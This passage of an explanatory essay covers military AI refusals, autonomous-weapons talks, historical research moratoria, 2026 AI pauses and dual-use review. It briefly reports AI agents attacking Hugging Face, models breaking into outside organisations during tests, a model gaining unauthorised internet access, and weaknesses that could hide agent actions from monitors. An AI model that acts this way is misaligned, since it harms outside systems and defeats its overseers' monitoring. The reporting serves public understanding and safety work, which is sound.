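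Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The defence procurement statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this does not describe a supplier who openly enforces contract terms in good faith. She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

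On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he accepted the Pentagon's worry that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". An earlier disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation overseas had added to that worry. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an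 essential contract term and not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

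After the September ruling, the department could keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

Other companies were more willing to go along with the Pentagon's push for wider use, and Kraus names Google as one of them. He does not give the terms each company accepted, so it is unclear whether any kept limits of its own.

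The appeals ruling may discourage developers from selling to the department while refusing some uses, as Anthropic tried to do. A supplier that trains such limits into its model can now lose its place in the supply chain for doing so. It would be safer for the company to accept every lawful use or to stay out of military work from the start.

### Whether others do the work anyway

The obvious objection to refusing is that someone else will do the work, so those who refuse lose money and influence and achieve nothing. The record supports much of this objection.

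KAIST carried on with military research itself, so nobody had to take over. In August 2020 it signed an agreement on AI research with Hanwha Systems, the same partner as before (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). In 2023 one of its professors won 12.95 billion won ($9.9 million) from a government fund for defence projects to develop drones (The Korea Times, 2023). That July KAIST opened a centre for self-driving military vehicles with another Hanwha company. By July 2025 it was also running a centre for "intelligent swarm systems" in defence, where the arms maker LIG Nex1 was working on interception and on cooperative combat between manned and unmanned systems (The Asia Business Daily, *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*). KAIST's promise evidently left room for a great deal of work on military autonomy, though none of this proves that the university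 broke it, since humans may control whatever weapons such swarms carry.

When Google left Project Maven, a successor was ready. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computers. Maven continued to use Google's algorithms, which the new contractor maintained. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* describes contract records showing that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in. By December 2019, nine months after Google's contract ended, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reported that the data company Palantir had replaced Google. Palantir had begun working with Maven in 2018, so it was partly an existing supplier whose share grew. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting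 tool* found that Palantir received a $91.2 million contract in September 2020.

A second, quieter refusal came in early 2020, when Apple bought the company that was maintaining Google's algorithms and ended the company's work on Maven. This did not stop the programme either. By 2026 every branch of the US armed forces was using Maven, and it had reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president.

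Anthropic's case is harder to judge because it is recent. In July 2026, less than five months after the refusal, Kraus wrote that other companies had been more accommodating. Still, the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it did not expect an immediate replacement. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so one company's refusal matters more than one engineer's, but its effect shrinks quickly once a competitor with a similar model agrees to the terms.

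The objection that refusal makes no difference is weaker if refusal only has to delay the work or make it more expensive. One member of the Maven team blamed resistance at Google for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that Maven would have prevented the mistake if the protest had not delayed the project. Critics who accept his claim cannot also say that refusal made no difference. But the claim is hard to check, because the technology had problems of its own. American special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and even after the technology improved, more than half of its detections were wrong.

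Refusal also changed who did the work. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one person on the project said that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". The people who stay on a project after others leave in protest are likely to have fewer doubts about it. Manson reports that one applicant to the early Maven team said he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", and that the team celebrated the answer and offered him a job. This is one anecdote from before the Google protest, so it is not evidence of how the protest affected the staff, but it illustrates why it matters who replaces people who refuse.

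### The case for taking part

Supporters of military AI first argue that it helps countries defend themselves. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American corps using Maven shared as many as 70 targets with the Ukrainians on some days, and the addition of guided rockets made it easier for Ukraine to strike them. Engineers who refuse such work also withhold it from a country under attack. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, told Manson that adversaries would make the choice for the United States. Each side can say this about the other, which is how rivalry lowers the threshold for attack. Since people made the final decisions in Ukraine, Maven's success there is better evidence for AI that helps find targets than for weapons that choose their own.

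A second argument is that careful engineers can make these systems safer if they stay. During one American raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Better detection could prevent attacks on civilians or on a country's own troops. But it could also make strikes so quick and easy that commanders order more of them, including in places where civilians are at risk. Kraus concludes that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

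Anthropic's experience also counts against the hope that people can influence a project from inside. It was already a supplier on classified networks, and it tried to impose limits through both its contract and the training of its models. The department responded by excluding it. Engineers inside a project can make a system more accurate if the customer wants accuracy, but they have much less power to prevent a use that the customer wants.

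The remaining argument is democratic: it seems wrong for an AI company to decide what the country's armed forces may do when voters cannot remove its head as they can remove a government. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, welcomed the September ruling, saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command." Tegmark, who wants strict limits on AI, partly agrees. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, he said that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write the limits into law.

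This is a good argument for legislation, and for letting the government buy from someone else. It is a weaker defence of the sanctions, which also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the department. Allowing "any lawful use" also gives legislators little control over autonomous weapons when they have passed few rules about them. The general laws of war apply, but no treaty yet deals specifically with such weapons.

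### The United Nations talks

A treaty could address much of the replacement objection, because it would stop governments that joined from hiring others to do the work. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 agreement has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

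The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st, after overnight negotiations. Beforehand, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether they should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy use of drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept such rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and several formal meetings were cancelled earlier in the week because of Russia's procedural objections.

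Under the conference's compromise, the expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

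The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want roughly the same treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot predict or control well enough, and it would restrict the rest. Negotiators could agree to this without first settling every dispute about "meaningful human control", but they would still have to define how much control is enough for the weapons that remain legal.

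InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials say states should prepare to negotiate outside the consensus system. States did this to conclude a ban in 2008 on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. South Korea did not join the ban, and the Hanwha group was still making cluster munitions when KAIST opened its centre ten years later. But Norway had excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion state investment fund over ethical concerns, so a company can lose investment over such weapons even when its own government permits them.

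## Stopping a line of research by common agreement

When some engineers refuse a project, the customer can hire others. A moratorium prevents this if everyone who could do the work stops at the same time. To achieve that, the parties must define the halted research clearly enough that a scientist can tell whether a given experiment counts. They must include the people able to do the work, or somebody with power over those people. They also need a way to detect anyone who continues, and a condition for restarting, because a halt without one tends to end when somebody loses patience.

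Biologists came close to meeting all four in the 1970s, which is why people who want a pause in AI so often mention Asilomar.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. He intended to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, although Berg's laboratory strain did not. Robert Pollack and other biologists feared that the altered bacteria could escape and give laboratory workers cancer. Berg joined the DNA but did not put it into *E. coli*.

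Berg's restraint alone could not settle the matter for long. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to insert foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Their method meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had put off. Worried colleagues wrote to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

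In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic-resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar carriers. For animal DNA in general, they urged only caution. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

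The eleven Americans had no authority over other laboratories, whether abroad or in their own buildings, and they proposed no inspections, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

The meeting was in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers included ventilated hoods, restricted access and rooms kept at low air pressure so that air flows in but not out. Biological barriers were bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that could grow only in particular hosts.

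Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment. Experiments with species that did not normally exchange genes needed at least low-risk containment, and those that could make an organism more harmful needed moderate or high containment. Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria required moderate containment and weakened hosts, but this work could move to simpler laboratories as safer hosts became available. The participants ruled out a few experiments, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

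A biologist could therefore restart a halted experiment by improving the safeguards, which gave biologists a reason to invent better ones. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, led a team that spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that cannot grow without chemicals the human gut lacks. The scheme's weakness was that its estimated risk levels were informed guesses, because nobody had yet had an accident with recombinant DNA.

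In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines and could withdraw funding from laboratories that ignored them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none. By March 1978 a group of experts had concluded that the danger to the general public was too small to matter in practice, and the NIH soon began to relax the rules. The historian Susan Wright attributes part of the later expansion to economic pressure and friendlier politics after 1979. The guidelines still exist in a much revised form. Local committees review the riskier work, and much routine gene splicing is exempt.

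### Why the biologists complied

Scientists gave up little during the halt. It covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months before the conference replaced it with rules, and they could do other work in the meantime. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and Genentech, the company that began the biotechnology industry, was not founded until 1976.

Cheating would also have been hard to hide. A biologist gained little from a secret result, since careers depend on publication, and publishing would have revealed the experiment. Few laboratories had the skills at first, and they relied on one another for materials. Cohen asked people who wanted his plasmid to promise not to use it for the hazardous experiments. Most of the laboratories also depended on government grants.

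These conditions weakened as soon as researchers had a prize to compete for. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing rivals to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The Soviet Union was also building a secret biological weapons programme that drew on the new genetics. A system that relied on publications to detect violations could not catch work that was never meant to be published.

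Critics object to how the biologists ran Asilomar. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Few outsiders took part, so the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also judged how dangerous they were. Twenty years later, Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer wrote that the scientists' openness had helped them avoid restrictive legislation.

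The narrow agenda was probably necessary, since 140 people were unlikely to agree on biological weapons and the future of human heredity in four days. The participants also turned out to have overestimated the hazards, which one would not expect if they had been acting out of self-interest. The complaint about outsiders is harder to answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of ordinary residents to study it. After some months the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards. Lay people could evidently handle the question, so the organisers of Asilomar had little reason to fear consulting them.

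### Edited babies and mirror life

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to go ahead with it until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born.

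The summit's norm was weak in all four parts. It was a statement of what would be irresponsible, and the organisers did not call it a moratorium. Fertility clinics around the world had most of the necessary skills. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans or of the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. The condition for going ahead was so loose that a determined researcher could decide he had met it. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies had listed circumstances in which editing embryos might be acceptable, and He Jiankui claimed the committee's support.

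Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, had called for a fixed-term moratorium, after which each country could decide for itself under agreed conditions. Governments never adopted it as a treaty, but China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime, dozens of other countries prohibit heritable editing, and a third summit in 2023 called it unacceptable for the time being. Even so, commercial pressure is growing, and in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research into editing embryos.

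Scientists set a limit on mirror life research at a much earlier stage. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one. Their proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of these natural checks could fail against a mirror bacterium, and it might spread through people, animals and plants.

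In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. The group included many of the people able to do the work, and several had wanted to build such cells. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards one. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so they were asking people to give up plans rather than existing businesses. Mirror versions of single molecules could make useful drugs, and researchers still disagree about whether to stop only at a living cell or earlier, at a mirror ribosome, the machinery that a cell would need to make its proteins. Nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, and the restraint remains voluntary.

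### Calls for a pause in AI

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the letter on autonomous weapons, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the companies would not agree quickly. None of the leading companies paused their training. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded a rival AI company, xAI, the same year.

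The proposal roughly defined which models it covered, but there was no agreed way to measure how powerful a model would be before training it. It set an end date rather than a condition for ending. Its main weakness was that the people who signed it did not run the laboratories that would have had to stop.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the idea of stopping research "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment experiments, but outside evaluators, secure computer systems and laws also take years to set up, and people could have started on those without a dangerous model to study.

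In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100,000 others signed. The statement sets a clearer condition for restarting than the 2023 letter did, and like the mirror-life appeal it concerns something nobody has built. But a company cannot be sure in advance whether its next training run will produce superintelligence. Unlike the chemists who gave up mirror cells, AI companies also have enormous businesses that depend on moving towards the thing they would be giving up.

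US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since taken up the idea of a ban, with a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The pressure began to come from inside the companies in July 2026, when staff at leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in his essay that September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and had therefore been advancing much faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions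 of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the choice of "pace" over "pause" to a kind of fatalism, in which people in the industry assume that somebody will build whatever can be built and hope only to slow progress enough for safeguards to catch up.

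Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be left to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order benefits the one in the lead.

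### The pauses of 2026

By then both companies had actually stopped some of their work. Anthropic delayed another stage of it in November.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a coming model was dangerously good at cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment work |
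| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins at outside organisations during security tests | External cyber tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet | Training of its most capable models, and their evaluation and use with tools | 11 days, to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
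| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory security and alignment |

The upcoming model in the first row was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

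OpenAI's September pause has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried the company's announcement of 23 October that training had restarted on the 1st. Before restarting, OpenAI barred the models from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. It then repaired the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents discovered no route to the internet that they could trivially use while hiding from the company's monitors. (OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but that is a decision about who gets a model and not about research.)

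This is a better restart condition than a date because the safeguards had to withstand an attack first. But OpenAI designed, graded and reported on the test itself, three weeks after the event. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

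Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment before it trained the next generation. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

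None of these pauses was a moratorium, because each company acted alone and only on its own behalf. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August's lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

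### The race between laboratories

Why would a company that thinks everyone should slow down keep going? Suppose two laboratories, A and B, share a market worth 10 units. If both pause, or both continue, each gets 5. If only one continues, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Continuing is also dangerous, and each laboratory that continues imposes an expected harm of 3 on itself and 3 on its rival. The numbers are invented, but they give this table:

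| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by continuing and 5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and −2 by pausing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get −1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their own position in much this way. The table leaves out everyone else, who would also suffer the harm but gain no part of the market.

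In the table, a laboratory that continues gains 4 from the market and bears 3 of the harm itself. If it expected to bear 5, it would do better to pause, even alone. The dilemma therefore depends on how much harm the companies expect to bear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He does not think so, and he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part of this view more than he argues for it. In the table, their disagreement is about whether a laboratory that continues would bear a harm of 3 or 5.

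An agreement to pause can be easier to sustain if the two laboratories face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each pauses until the other breaks the agreement, after which both continue their research for good. A laboratory that breaks the agreement gains 1 extra unit now but loses 6 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if there is always at least a one-in-seven chance of another round. That condition is easy to meet, and it may explain why people in small, stable groups so often keep informal bargains. But this holds only if each side quickly sees what the other has done. It also fails if one round decides everything, as many people in AI expect of recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successors without human guidance.

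Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates the problem. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is sensible for a single company, because a laboratory that is well ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. But it would hardly work as a rule for everybody, because two laboratories cannot both be ahead of each other. At most one of them would pause, and only until the other caught up, so neither would pause when the race was closest.

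The November delay fits this policy well. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but one that a company in the lead could bear, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

The stock market may add to the pressure. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and Martin expects such reactions to pull companies away from caution. The evidence from November suggests the opposite but is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company was listed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Anthropic also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

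### Checking that a company has stopped

Much of the problem would go away if each of the two laboratories could see what the other was doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's own delay shows why verification is needed. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside the company could know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original date in November or will see pretraining start in January. The author does believe that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus already provides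 a weak form of verification for these companies. It can show that a delay took place, but not whether the company used the time well.

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Safety and security work is exempt. The Tech Trenches author objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. This is a serious gap, because an experiment on how a model reasons could serve either safety or capabilities research, and an evaluator working alongside the researchers would have to judge their intentions.

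On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI wants to track progress by a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so two companies could not easily use it to check each other's progress.

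### Making a pause binding

The companies could sign an agreement to hold back, but competitors who agree to withhold a product may be breaking antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The biologists of 1974 didn't face this obstacle because they had no product to sell.

A law would remove it and also change the payoffs. In the table, continuing is worth 1 unit more than pausing, so any certain penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is twice what a laboratory earns when both pause. Better inspection and higher fines can substitute for each other to some extent, but a law without inspectors would need ruinous fines.

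Amodei now wants such a law, with compliance compulsory as it is in aviation and medicine. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his proposals. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training as well as release. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei would also forbid training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have a government agency set the levels.

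Whether a limit applies to computing power or to capability affects how it can be verified. An inspector can estimate computing power from chips and electricity before a training run begins. Capability is closer to what people fear, but a company can fully test it only once the model exists, and by then the riskiest part may be over. Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it could drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

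Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is loud and public, and business tends to lose power over issues that voters care about. The effect on smaller companies would depend heavily on the threshold for being a "frontier" company, and Amodei has not proposed one.

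So far the federal government has produced something much softer. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for break-ins to other people's systems.
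2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the whole and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass while meeting different standards.

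None of the accord's four layers commits a company to stop any kind of research, so the accord does not meet the first requirement of a moratorium. One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that the others train on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. The accord could still be useful to a later moratorium, which would also need outside auditors and regular meetings on common standards.

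An American law would also not bind China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

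ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt the common fear that China would overtake the United States if American laboratories slowed down. By its estimate, Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have proven, and pick up ideas from published research. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and slow down too. The article concludes that limits on American computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

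These are rough estimates of something that both sides keep partly secret. If they are about right, the United States could slow down for some months without needing anyone else's agreement, but the slowdown of years that Lifland has in mind would require a deal with China. Supporters of such a deal accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspectors could carry secrets from one side to the other.

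## Reviewing research for misuse

In dual-use review, someone other than the researchers checks each project for possible misuse, whereas a moratorium stops every experiment of a given kind. Review suits fields such as microbiology and AI, where most projects are useful and only a few are dangerous.

Whoever designs a review has to decide which projects it covers, who judges them, what powers the judges have, and when the review happens. Reviewers cannot read everything, so they need a rule for selecting projects. The people who know enough to judge a project are often colleagues or competitors of whoever proposed it. Their powers can range from giving advice to withholding money. If they review a project before it starts, they can still change the experiment, but they have to guess what it will show. Waiting until it is over means they know the results but can only influence who else learns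 them.

### The seven experiments of concern

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The US National Academies asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to keep biologists from helping terrorists by mistake. In its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the committee listed seven kinds of experiment that others should review before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

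1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee defined the trigger by outcomes instead of techniques, so the list did not go out of date when laboratories found new ways to alter a virus. But ordinary work can produce the same outcomes. A microbiologist who studies antibiotic resistance, for example, may breed resistant bacteria every week. Reviewers can therefore use the list to find projects that need a closer look, but not to decide which ones are too dangerous.

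Fink's committee wanted the local biosafety committees that had grown out of Asilomar to do the first review, with a national board to advise them. In 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only make recommendations.

### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by then it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. It did not pass easily between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two NIH-funded teams tried to find out in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. Both teams produced a virus that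 spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

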